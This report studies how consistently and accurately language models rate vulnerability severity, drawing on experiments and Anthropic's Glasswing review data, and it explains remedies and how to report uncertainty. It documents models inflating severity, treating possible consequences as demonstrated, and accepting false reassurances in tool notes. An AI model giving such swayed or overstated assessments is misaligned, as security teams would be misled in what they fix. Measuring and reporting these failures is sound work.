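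A model can give the same wrong answer every time, as an early experiment showed. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) used their test system, SecLLMHolmes, to ask models whether pieces of code contained a particular flaw. They ran some of the tests ten times at temperature zero, and GPT-4 still changed its answers between runs. GPT-3.5 was perfectly consistent, but on one program that could write past the end of a memory buffer, it missed the flaw in all ten runs with five of the six prompts. With the sixth prompt, it reported the flaw every time, but it also did so every time for the corrected program.

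These models are long obsolete, but newer ones can make the same kind of mistake. One of Snyk's test applications contains a function that looks like a database query but only prints the text it receives. The Claude models reported an SQL injection flaw there in all 25 runs, although there was no database to attack.

### What ten runs tell an analyst

Suppose a model rates one CVE record ten times and gives 9.8 in six runs and 8.8 in four. An analyst could summarize the runs in three ways:

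| Summary | Result | What it tells the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (6 × 9.8 + 4 × 8.8) / 10 = 9.4 | The average level of the ratings, but not that they disagree |
| Majority vote | 9.8, Critical | The commonest answer, but not how close the vote was |
| Full spread | 9.8 six times, 8.8 four times | That the model is undecided between Critical and High |

The mean, 9.4, is the least useful because no run gave that score. It would fit a version of the flaw with low instead of high impact on availability, which no run proposed. The vote returns a rating that the model gave, but ten runs are too few to establish which rating the model favors. A six-to-four split would be unsurprising if the model answered 9.8 anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent of the time.

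The spread is most useful with the vectors beside it. If all four 8.8 ratings have "user interaction required" and the other judgments match, the ratings differ only on whether a victim has to do something, and the analyst can look for that in the vendor's advisory. If two of the four instead have "low privileges required", the analyst has two facts to check. If both conditions apply, the correct score is 8.0, which none of the runs gave.

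Sometimes a vulnerability record supports more than one rating. Zhang and colleagues describe a CVE record that covered two ways to attack the same software, one complex and one simple. The organization that rated it used the scenario with the highest impact, but other raters might combine features of both. When a model alternates between two ratings of such a record, the cause may be ambiguity in the record, which more runs won't resolve.

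### Rewording the prompt and reordering the options

A rating shouldn't depend on whether the prompt lists "none" before "high" or asks the model to "assess" a flaw instead of "rate" it. To check this, a tester rewords the prompt and description in several ways that keep every relevant fact, shuffles the answer options, and counts how many flaws get a different vector or tier. Measuring accuracy alone can miss these changes. If a new wording makes 10 right ratings wrong and 10 wrong ratings right, accuracy stays the same although 20 ratings have changed.

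The tester also has to subtract the rating changes that would have happened without the rewording. If 12 percent of ratings change after a rewording but 8 percent change when the tester repeats the original prompt, the rewording accounts for only about 4 percentage points.

The rewording also has to be neutral. For code, *Beyond True or False* (2026) uses 26 kinds of edit that leave a program's behavior unchanged, such as renaming variables. Two of its authors marked the lines that cause each flaw so that the edits wouldn't touch them, and a compiler checked the results. For written descriptions, the equivalent is to have a person confirm that the new version supports the same eight judgments. "Attackers can run code" and "attackers may be able to run code" are not the same claim. (Alarming or soothing language needs a different test, since there the direction of the change matters.)

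SecLLMHolmes shows how much a small change of prompt could matter in 2023. The table gives GPT-4's results on the vulnerable program that GPT-3.5 kept missing, at temperature zero:

| Role given to GPT-4 | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 |
| "Helpful assistant" | 8 of 10 |
| "Security expert" | 2 of 10 |

One program isn't enough to show that "helpful assistant" is the better role. Ullah, Han and colleagues also report that renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, led to wrong answers in 26 percent of cases for Google's PaLM 2 and 17 percent for GPT-4. Some of those edits were deliberately misleading, such as renaming a safe function "vulnerable", so the percentages overstate the effect of neutral edits.

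More recently, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* tested ten models on security questions, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the prompting mode, which is a larger change than rewording the prompt, moved every model's score, by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40. In tests of general knowledge, reordering the answer choices has changed accuracy by up to about 6 points. Neither result shows how often rewording a prompt changes a CVSS vector, so a team should measure that with its own prompt.

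More accurate models still need this test. *SoK* (2025) compared six language models and found little correlation between their accuracy on ordinary code and their robustness on code altered to mislead them.

### Changing the model version

A new version may rate flaws differently even if it is better overall. The test is to keep a fixed set of flaws, known as an anchor set, and have both versions rate it with the same prompt. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this:

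Drift = number of cases whose outcome changed / number of cases tested

A change isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new version may have corrected an old error. The statistic also depends on what the tester counts as an outcome. If the tester compares only tiers, a flaw that is still rated High, but for a different reason, won't count as a change.

As with rewording, drift between versions has to be compared with a baseline, which here is how often two runs of the old version disagree. Suppose a team has 200 anchor flaws. Two runs of the old version put 8 of them (4 percent) in different tiers, while the old and new versions disagree on 30 (15 percent). Run-to-run variation can't explain most of those 30 disagreements. If 26 of the 30 flaws moved up and 4 moved down, the new version is also rating flaws higher. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would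 occur less than once in 10,000 times.

The best experiments on version changes come from outside security. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Fifteen of 22 papers moved from acceptable to unacceptable between Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 5.5 (September 2026), and none moved the other way. When the same version repeated the review, only one paper's verdict changed. So a model can give nearly the same verdicts from run to run and still change many of them when the provider updates it.

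The order of the papers changed much less than the verdicts. On another 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they rated acceptable differed by 44 points. If the same is true of severity ratings, a team that works down a ranked list would notice little after an update, while a team with a rule such as "patch everything Critical within three days" might have far more or far less to do. A reminder in the prompt may not help, since the gap between the versions was still 79 points when Guo told both that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted.

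*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested five model version changes on student essays and found that scores shifted measurably each time, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. An anchor set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, though detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. A similar number of flaws might be enough for severity ratings, but these take fewer distinct values than essay scores and tend to cluster, so a security team should start with more than 20.

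Direct evidence from security is weaker. In Tal and colleagues' test, every extra finding from Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in more than one run, while 47 percent of those from Opus 4.7 appeared in only one. But they ran Opus 4.6 on medium effort and Opus 4.7 on maximum effort, so the difference may not be due to the model version.

Providers can also change the service without changing the model's name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it one day, but failed one test when the model wrote it again the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the provider's systems was the cause. Ordinary variation between runs could equally explain the failure, and only repeated runs on both days could distinguish the two explanations.

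### Contradictions within one answer

When a model returns a vector, a score, a tier and an explanation, they may be inconsistent with each other. Code can check the first three by calculating the score from the vector and the tier from the score. The statistic is the share of answers in which everything matches.

The small untrained model that Dixit and colleagues tested almost never gave a score that matched its own vector, and larger models also make scoring errors. In *Narratives Mislead*, both DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 (405B) gave 9.8 for a vector whose correct score is 10.0. DeepSeek's answer relied on a value supposedly remembered from the "official calculator", and Llama's used a made-up number for scope. Claude Opus 5.5, which had a Python interpreter, calculated every score correctly, but it was tested on only four reports.

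The explanation is harder to check because someone has to read it. In one SecLLMHolmes test, a PaLM 2 model noted that a program failed to block several dangerous characters and that an attacker might use them to inject commands. It then concluded that the program was safe from command injection. For a severity rating, the reader should check whether each judgment follows from the reason given for it. For example, an explanation that mentions an "unauthenticated attacker" can't support "low privileges required", because an unauthenticated attacker has no privileges.

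### What the remedies cost and what they miss

No single remedy deals with all of these problems:

| Remedy | Main cost | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the score in code | A few hours of programming | Every wrong judgment in the vector |
| Give the model fixed written rules | Analysts' time to write and update them | Mistakes in the rules; facts missing from the description |
| Take a majority vote of five runs | Five times the model fees | Mistakes that most runs share |
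| Send unstable cases to a person | Repeated runs and analysts' time | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
| Fix the model version and keep an anchor set | Analysts' time to rate the set; a new test for each update | Mistakes the old version already made |

Calculating the score in code should come first because it takes little effort and is easy to verify. Dixit and colleagues tested their calculator on 86,870 CVE records, and it matched every published score.

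Fixed rules can make a model's answers very consistent. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), five separate language-model sessions sorted past vulnerabilities using a fixed catalogue of causes. Their agreement was at least 0.95 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. But a single analyst had built the catalogue, and the sessions' agreement doesn't show that its categories were right.

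People benefit from fixed rules as well, though perhaps less. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight participants rated 25 threats to a payment system for AI agents. They answered set questions, and the researchers calculated the severity tiers from their answers. Agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80), but with so few threats the plausible range ran from 0.52 to 0.98. The people who re-rated flaws in Wunder's survey were much less consistent, though the survey deliberately used divisive cases.

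Voting helps least when a model's ratings are least consistent. If a model gives its preferred answer 90 percent of the time, a vote of five runs returns that answer 99 percent of the time. If it gives its preferred answer only 60 percent of the time, as in the ten-run example, a vote of five returns it 68 percent of the time and a vote of eleven only 75 percent. If the correct score in that example is 8.8, voting reduces accuracy, since a single run would be right 40 percent of the time and a vote of eleven only 25 percent. Sunkavalli found the same limit in essay scoring, where averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not as accurate as a trained human's. Voting across different models adds some variety, but Jafarikhah and colleagues found that models tend to misjudge many of the same flaws.

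Repeated runs are better used to find the cases that need human review. If a team rates 1,000 flaws three times each and the runs disagree on 150, reviewing those 150 would take 15 hours at six minutes per case, the time that Unal and Celiktas's analysts took. Three runs won't catch every unstable case. If a model gives a flaw one rating 60 percent of the time and another rating 40 percent of the time, three runs will all match 28 percent of the time, and five runs will all match 9 percent of the time.

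This method also can't catch an error that appears in every run, such as the SQL injection that the Claude models reported 25 times out of 25. *Narratives Mislead* recommends that a person review any High or Critical rating that rests on a chain of possible consequences, a change of scope or missing information, even when the runs agree. A team can add a random sample of the remaining stable ratings, including the low ones, because an analyst would otherwise have no reason to look at a serious flaw that the model consistently rates Low.

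## Measuring whether errors lean toward alarm or reassurance

Overrated flaws are easier to count than underrated ones, because someone usually investigates a flaw rated too high and finds that it is minor, while nobody may look at a flaw rated too low until an attacker does. A fair measure of whether a model's errors lean toward alarm or reassurance has to correct for this difference.

### Claude's ratings in Project Glasswing

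The largest body of field evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, 2026, Mythos had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them High or Critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had reproduced and re-rated 1,752 of those 6,202.

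| Reviewers' verdict on findings that Mythos rated High or Critical | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and High or Critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

The people who maintain the software gave still lower ratings. In September, Garrity compared ratings for findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them High or Critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that high. Therefore, in at least 40 of every 100 findings, Claude's rating was High or Critical and the maintainers' was below High. Garrity's post doesn't give the number of findings compared, and his employer, VulnCheck, sells its own data for prioritizing vulnerabilities.

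That number was probably small because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a maintainer's rating usually comes with a published security advisory. Bugs that maintainers thought too minor for an advisory would be missing, so the true gap could be wider. Maintainers may also play down flaws in their own software, which would make Claude's ratings look worse than they are. Under its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity.

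These results are much less favorable than the figures Anthropic gave when it announced Mythos. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent. The paper didn't say whether Mythos rated severity higher or lower than the contractors did in the 22 or so cases where they disagreed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called the result impressive but incomplete, partly because readers couldn't tell how often Mythos had flagged sound code.

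Carlini and colleagues suggested that if the 89 percent exact agreement held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high ones. It didn't hold in the larger review in May, when 31 percent of the valid findings fell below High. With 89 percent agreement, at most 11 percent could have done so. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic was sending its highest-severity bugs to the contractors first, after a second Mythos agent had screened out minor ones.

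On November 2, Anthropic (2026) published a fuller comparison that shows the direction of every disagreement. It covers 1,868 findings that both Claude and an outside firm rated, with Claude's initial ratings in the rows and the firms' ratings in the columns.

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
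| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

Claude's rating exactly matched the firms' for 88.0 percent of findings. Of the other 225 findings, Claude rated 169 higher than the firms did and 56 lower. It called 132 of the 169 Critical, and the firms agreed with only 56 percent of all its Critical ratings. A team that reserves its emergency procedures for Critical flaws would therefore be misled far more often than one would expect from the overall agreement.

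In this table, the firms upheld 1,373 of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated High or Critical, or 96 percent. That is much higher than May's figure, which was 62 percent, or 69 percent excluding findings that weren't real. Selection is probably the main reason for the gap. By May, reviewers had already moved 493 real findings below High, but the November table contains only 57 such cases, so most of the 493 can't be in it. The table covers findings on Anthropic's ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, so a finding that a firm downgraded was less likely to reach the ledger and count as a disagreement. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, more than three times the number in the table.

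| Date in 2026 | Who re-rated the findings | Which findings | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors | Highest-severity bugs first | 198 | 89% exact agreement |
| May | Six firms and a few Anthropic staff | Only those Claude rated High or Critical | 1,752 | 62.4% confirmed High or Critical |
| September | Maintainers, in VulnCheck's count | Ledger findings that a maintainer had rated | Not given | High or Critical: Claude 91.5%, maintainers 51.3% |
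| November | Outside firms | Ledger findings that a firm had reviewed | 1,868 | 88.0% exact agreement |

The May figure is the best guide to how reliable a High or Critical rating from Mythos was, since it includes the findings that failed review. Anthropic says the firms' ratings are lower because projects often have their own severity rules, which the firms take into account and Claude doesn't see when it rates a finding. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, points out that the ledger gives no CVSS vectors, so readers can't tell which judgments push Claude's ratings up, or even whether all the raters used the same method.

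### What a review of the top ratings can't find

The May review covered only findings that Mythos had rated High or Critical. Reviewers could confirm or lower those ratings, but they did not see any serious flaws that Mythos had rated Medium or Low. A review that samples this way will show over-rating in almost any model, including one that mostly under-rates.

Suppose two invented models each rate 1,000 flaws as serious or minor:

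| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rated serious | 340 | 340 |
| Of these, actually minor (over-rated) | 70 | 70 |
| Rated minor | 660 | 660 |
| Of these, actually serious (under-rated) | 30 | 130 |

If reviewers check only the flaws rated serious, the models look identical, each with 79 percent of those ratings confirmed and 70 over-ratings. But Model Y under-rates flaws almost twice as often as it over-rates them, and reviewers miss the under-ratings because they don't check the flaws rated low. They can find this kind of error by checking a random sample of the low ratings. If they checked 66 of the 660, they would expect to find about 3 serious flaws for Model X and 13 for Model Y, and could multiply by ten to estimate the totals.

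In Glasswing, the outside firms had reviewed only about 1 percent of the candidates rated Medium or Low by May 22. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that they had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates by that date. About 1,750 of the reviewed candidates had high ratings, which leaves around 150 of the 16,817 rated Medium or Low.

The November table allows a first estimate of how many serious flaws the unchecked candidates might contain. Of 438 findings that Claude rated Medium or Low, the firms raised 38 (8.7 percent) to High or Critical. The firms rated five of those Critical, including three that Claude had rated Low. If the same share applied to all 16,817 candidates, nearly 1,500 serious flaws would have been rated Medium or Low in May. The true number is probably lower, because a finding that a firm upgraded was more likely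 to reach the ledger, and some of the unchecked candidates won't be real. Even 2 percent would be more than 300 flaws.

### Random errors that look like alarm

Even if reviewers check every rating, the mix of cases can make errors appear to lean toward alarm or reassurance. Suppose a model rates 100 vulnerabilities using the SSVC decision tree, whose outcomes in rising order of urgency are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. The correct outcome is Track for 90 of them and Attend for 10. The model gets 40 percent of each group wrong, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other three outcomes.

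- Of the 90 Track cases, the model misrates 36. All 36 errors are upward, because no level is lower than Track.
- Of the 10 Attend cases, it misrates 4. Two of the three wrong answers are lower than Attend and one is higher, so on average 2.67 of these errors are downward and 1.33 upward.

Over-ratings = 36 + 1.33 = 37.33

Under-ratings = 2.67

Ratio = 37.33 / 2.67 = 14

The model over-rates 14 times as often as it under-rates, even though it has no bias toward alarm. If most correct ratings were at the top of the scale, the same random errors would look like a bias toward reassurance. A signed error, such as the +0.33 points for Dixit and colleagues' trained model, also needs to be checked against where the correct ratings fall on the scale.

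This affects how to read the SSVC results of Al Haddad and colleagues. About 79 percent of their correct outcomes were Track. A model that misrated every level equally often and at random would therefore make between 4 and 13 over-ratings for each under-rating, depending on how the other 21 percent were distributed. Random errors could explain ChatGPT's ratio of about 10 and DeepSeek's of 12, but Claude 3 Haiku's 33 would require a lean toward alarm. Gemini's 1.5 suggests a lean toward reassurance.

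One way to distinguish a lean from a lopsided mix of cases is to look at the middle severity levels, where errors can go both ways. In the November Glasswing table, the firms rated 1,222 findings High. Claude rated 110 of these too high and 33 too low, even though there is only one tier above High and two below it. Across the whole table, Claude over-rated 169 findings and under-rated 56. If each tier's errors had been spread evenly over the other three tiers, there would have been 99 over-ratings and 126 under-ratings. The mix of cases therefore can't explain the upward lean. The way findings were selected still might, because firms mostly reviewed findings that Claude had rated highly, although the loss of downgraded findings from the ledger would make the lean look smaller.

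### Why severity ratings drift upward

*Narratives Mislead* is a cleaner test of direction because it evaluated the models on all 240 of its bug-bounty reports, whatever ratings they gave. Half of the reports were High or Critical, so random errors would have been too low about 64 percent of the time. But every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45 percent of the reports too high, and the worst rated 91 percent of them too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. A simple classifier that counts words put most of the same reports in Medium, so the overrating came from the language models and not just from the task.

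The study traces the drift to three habits seen in the models' reasoning on a few reports. One is treating possible consequences as demonstrated ones. For example, one report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned that someone could use it to plant login keys. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality High, though the agreed rating was None because the flaw itself discloses nothing.

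Models also mistake serious damage for a change of scope. An example in the CVSS specification describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. Scope is unchanged because Word and those files fall under the same security authority, but all eight models rated it as changed. A newer model rated it correctly, possibly because it had memorized the example.

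The last habit is to assume the worst when a fact is missing. One plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, and reports rarely give enough detail to rule out every such route, as a low score requires. Whether this habit counts as an error depends on the scoring rules. *Narratives Mislead* treats missing information as unknown, but the NVD tells its raters to assume the worst, so a model that follows the NVD's advice could still be marked as too alarmist under the paper's rules.

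One report shows how much both the wording and the reference matter. It describes a website that let users change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, scored the report in several forms:

| Rating | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, structured summary stating that the reporter claimed no account takeover | 2.4 |
| NVD | 3.5 |
| Opus 5.5, structured summary without that statement | 4.2 |
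| Opus 5.5, original report | 6.1 |
| Huntr, the bug-bounty platform | 8.1 |

Given the original report, Opus reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a new password and take over the account. The reporter had never claimed this. Opus's score of 6.1 is 2.6 points above the NVD's and 2.0 below Huntr's, so whether it is too high or too low depends on which reference is right. At least part of the difference between 4.2 and 2.4 came from how the summary described the reporter's claim. This is a single report, but other experiments have tested the effect of surrounding text on hundreds of cases.

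### Soothing words and earlier verdicts

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, showed eight models the same code with different introductions and asked whether it was safe or vulnerable. Their C and C++ test set had 435 vulnerable pieces of code and 435 harmless counterparts. They varied the introduction in three main ways:

- The prompt stressed either that recognizing safe code avoids needless delays, or that missing a vulnerability can lead to a damaging breach.
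- The prompt stated that an automated analysis had already marked the code safe, or vulnerable.
- The prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer, or to a newly hired junior developer.

None of this changes whether the code is vulnerable. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of replacing the reassuring version with the alarming one. The "false alarms" column covers harmless code, and the other columns cover vulnerable code.

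| Model | Stated consequences: flaws found | Stated consequences: false alarms | Earlier verdict: flaws found | Author: flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | +21.5 | +21.7 | −9.3 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.6 | +18.7 | +28.1 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.9 | +20.6 | +4.3 | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | +35.0 | +36.8 | +40.9 | +17.6 |

The statement about consequences shifted every model's judgments in the expected direction. The alarming version made the models more likely to call code vulnerable, but false alarms rose about as much as correct detections, so the models were no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

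Nearly all of that effect came from the soothing statement. On average, it lowered the share of flaws found by 25 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach changed it by less than one point. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with the danger of a breach, so the warning adds little, whereas a reason to approve code adds something new. They didn't test prompts in which the user says outright which answer he or she wants, but the soothing statement comes close because it implies that someone would welcome fewer alarms.

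Earlier verdicts had less predictable effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 followed them, but GPT 5.2 found more flaws when told that the code was safe. Large effects on individual cases can also cancel out, leaving an average near zero. The code author's reputation barely changed how many flaws Claude found in total, but Claude found 12 flaws only when the junior developer was named and another 15 only when the senior engineer was.

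These were yes-or-no judgments, and the models had to explain them in ten words or fewer, which may have limited their reasoning. Severity scores could respond differently. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that an irrelevant number in a prompt usually shifted the answers of six open models toward that number, though the size of the shift varied widely between models. The questions were not about security, but the finding is a reason to hide the vendor's score when asking a model for an independent one.

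A team can measure how wording affects severity ratings by writing neutral, alarming and soothing versions of each description with the same facts, having the model score all three, and subtracting the neutral score from the other two. The average signed difference for each kind of wording shows how far it moves the rating and in which direction. The alarming and soothing versions need separate averages because combining them would dilute an effect that appears in only one. Repeated runs of the neutral version show how much of the difference is noise.

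### False reassurance

Security tools often give a model both code and notes about it, and the notes can be wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether false reassurance or false alarm misleads models more. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and wrote notes in the style of a program-analysis tool. In some notes, they falsely described a flawed function as having a safety check or a fixed function as lacking one. They compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, so that only the truth of the note varied.

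The model deepseek-chat recognized 75 percent of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances. False alarms had the opposite of their intended effect, raising the share of fixed functions that the model correctly cleared from 67 to 79 percent. The model searched for and found checks that it was told were missing, but it often accepted claims that a check was present. It disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in only 28 percent.

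Liu and Gao then registered a prediction of the same asymmetry and tested it on seven more models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which each dropped 19 points when given false assurances. On average, false assurances shifted verdicts toward their claim by 16 points more than false alarms did. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the study's eleven configurations. The exception to the pattern was Kimi K2.6, which neither kind of note swayed because it called most functions vulnerable regardless.

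A model can overrate severity on average and still tend to underrate it when given a mistaken reassurance, such as an outdated note that a firewall blocks the attack. Measuring signed error on ordinary descriptions won't detect this weakness, because it appears only when the model is given such a reassurance.

Without any notes, deepseek-chat found only 45 percent of the flawed functions in the experiment. A related DeepSeek model that reasons before answering found 78 percent but correctly cleared only 36 percent of the fixed ones. Half of the functions were flawed, so an uneven mix of flawed and fixed functions can't explain either result. Because deepseek-chat leaned toward reassurance and the reasoning model toward alarm, a finding about language models in general may not hold for the one a team is using.

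Checklists may make models less accurate. In a small preliminary test with 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly when it worked through the code step by step, but only 5 or 6 when it went through a required list of possible problems. After finishing the list, it tended to declare the function safe.

When Liu and Gao had the model check each claim in a separate query, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. Feeding those results back to the model raised its detection of flaws under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent on new functions. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. Adding a warning to the original prompt at first produced a larger gain of 18 points, but the gain fell to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant when they repeated the test on other functions. A team that gives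 a model claims about the team's defenses should therefore have those claims checked separately, especially the reassuring ones.

### Is over-rating the safe error?

Many people would accept a model that leans toward alarm because they think a needless patch costs far less than a break-in. They are often right, and the difference in cost can be used to calculate how much caution is justified.

Let p be the probability that a flaw will lead to a successful attack unless the team acts now. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning urgent action that wasn't needed, and M the extra cost of a miss, meaning a failure to act when action was needed. If the team acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it waits, its expected loss is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

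p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose an emergency patch to a payment server costs $10,000 in overtime and lost sales, and a break-in would cost $190,000. The threshold is 10,000 / (10,000 + 190,000), or 5 percent. The team should act even when an attack is quite unlikely, because a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent.

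The low threshold already includes all the caution that the costs justify. Suppose the true probability for one flaw is 3 percent. Acting has an expected loss of 0.97 × $10,000 = $9,700, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.03 × $190,000 = $5,700, so the team should wait. If the model inflates the probability to 9 percent as a precaution, the team acts and loses $4,000 more on average, because the cost of a break-in is counted twice, once in the threshold and again in the probability.

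If the model triples every small probability, a team that sets its threshold at 5 percent acts when the true probability is only 1.7 percent. That would be correct only if a break-in cost $590,000 instead of $190,000, so the team has in effect tripled its estimate of the damage without deciding to. Dividing the model's figures by three would correct this only if the inflation were constant, and the experiments with soothing words suggest that it changes with the prompt.

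Different decisions also need different thresholds, as these invented costs illustrate:

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have an analyst read the report | $50 | $190,000 | 0.03% |
| Patch the payment server tonight | $10,000 | $190,000 | 5% |
| Take a hospital's scanners offline to patch them | $50,000 | $200,000 | 20% |

In the first row, reading a report takes so little effort that a filter for human review should let through almost anything plausible. A low review threshold does this without inflating the probability, so the team can use the same probability for the other two decisions. This row is still the best argument for tolerating alarm, because an over-rated flaw at least gets a second look, but a probability inflated to suit the first decision would be wrong for the third.

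The calculation also assumes that the team can act on every flaw above the threshold. When it can't, over-rating causes the team to miss urgent flaws, even if the model never under-rates one. Suppose 10 of this week's flaws are truly urgent and the team has time for 20. One model marks 100 flaws urgent, including all 10. If the team can't tell them apart and picks 20 at random, it will miss 8 of the 10 on average. Another model marks only 20 flaws urgent, including 8 of the 10. The team has time for all 20, so it misses only 2 urgent flaws.

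Open-source maintainers are already short of time. Anthropic says that a High or Critical bug found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

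## Reporting a rating and its uncertainty to a decision maker

The person who approves an emergency patch often knows about the flaw only from a short report. If that report doesn't show how uncertain the rating is, even an accurate rating can lead to a poor decision.

### What each reader has to decide

A security lead deciding which flaws the team will work on today needs the vector as well as the score, the evidence behind each doubtful judgment, and a list of facts that someone could still check.

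An executive makes decisions that a security lead usually can't make alone, such as taking the payment system offline on a Friday or postponing a product release. A vector is little help with these decisions because the executive needs to know what acting and waiting would each cost the business, how soon they must decide, and which unknown fact could reverse the decision.

A board sets the amount of risk the company will accept, approves the budget and checks whether managers are keeping to both. For that it needs figures collected over months, such as how many urgent flaws were not fixed by their deadlines and how many urgent ratings turned out to be wrong. A board rarely decides anything about a single flaw, so one belongs in a board report only if it could seriously harm the company.

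Some of the best evidence on senior readers comes from government intelligence rather than corporate security. CETaS, a security research center at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, studied how to present AI-based findings to strategic decision makers (*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, 2024). These readers' technical knowledge of AI varied greatly, and they trusted AI-based findings more readily when non-AI sources that people could interpret supported the findings. For a software flaw, that support could be a link to the vendor's advisory or a note that an engineer has reproduced the attack.

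### Four doubts behind one figure

A rating can be uncertain for four quite different reasons, and different people can resolve them.

| Question | What could answer it | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | Reproducing it, or comparing the report with the source code | A developer or security researcher |
| What does the description leave out? | The full advisory, the code change that fixed the flaw, or the vendor | An analyst |
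| Is this organization exposed? | The software inventory and a test of the network | The system's owner |
| Will anyone exploit it? | EPSS and reports of attacks help, but nothing settles it in advance | Nobody, until it happens |

A vulnerability description can leave out a fact without any sign that something is missing. The published description of CVE-2024-0149, a flaw in an NVIDIA driver, mentions unauthorized file access and limited information disclosure. The model that Dixit and colleagues trained reasonably classified the flaw as an exposure of sensitive information. The NVD classified it as an out-of-bounds read, a memory error that the description never mentions.

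A single figure hides which of the four doubts matters. Suppose a team estimates the chance of a successful attack through each of three invented flaws:

| | Flaw A | Flaw B | Flaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw is real | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| The organization is exposed, if the flaw is real | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Someone exploits it, if both are true | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a successful attack (the product) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.6% |

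A report that gave only the last row would make the three look alike. With the costs used earlier for the payment server ($10,000 for a needless patch and $190,000 for a break-in), all three are above the 5 percent threshold, so the team would patch all of them tonight.

But the team could do better by checking two of the flaws before patching. If a developer tries to reproduce flaw A, the report has an even chance of proving false, which would save the team a needless $10,000 patch. The check is therefore worth about $5,000, provided the developer finishes before an attacker gets in. An inventory check is worth the same for flaw B. Neither check is likely to change the decision for flaw C, so the team should patch it without checking.

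A model that reports "85 percent confidence" in a rating is even less helpful, because the reader can't tell whether the figure is the chance that the flaw exists, that the vector is right, or that the NVD would agree with the vector.

### The 9.8 flaw with one fact missing

Take the flaw that scored 9.8 in the first worked example, and suppose that the description omits what privileges the attacker needs. The other seven judgments are clear. The impact part of the score stays at 5.873, and only the ease of attack changes:

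| Privileges required | Constant | Exploitability | Sum with impact | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low | 0.62 | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
| High | 0.27 | 1.235 | 7.108 | 7.2 | High |

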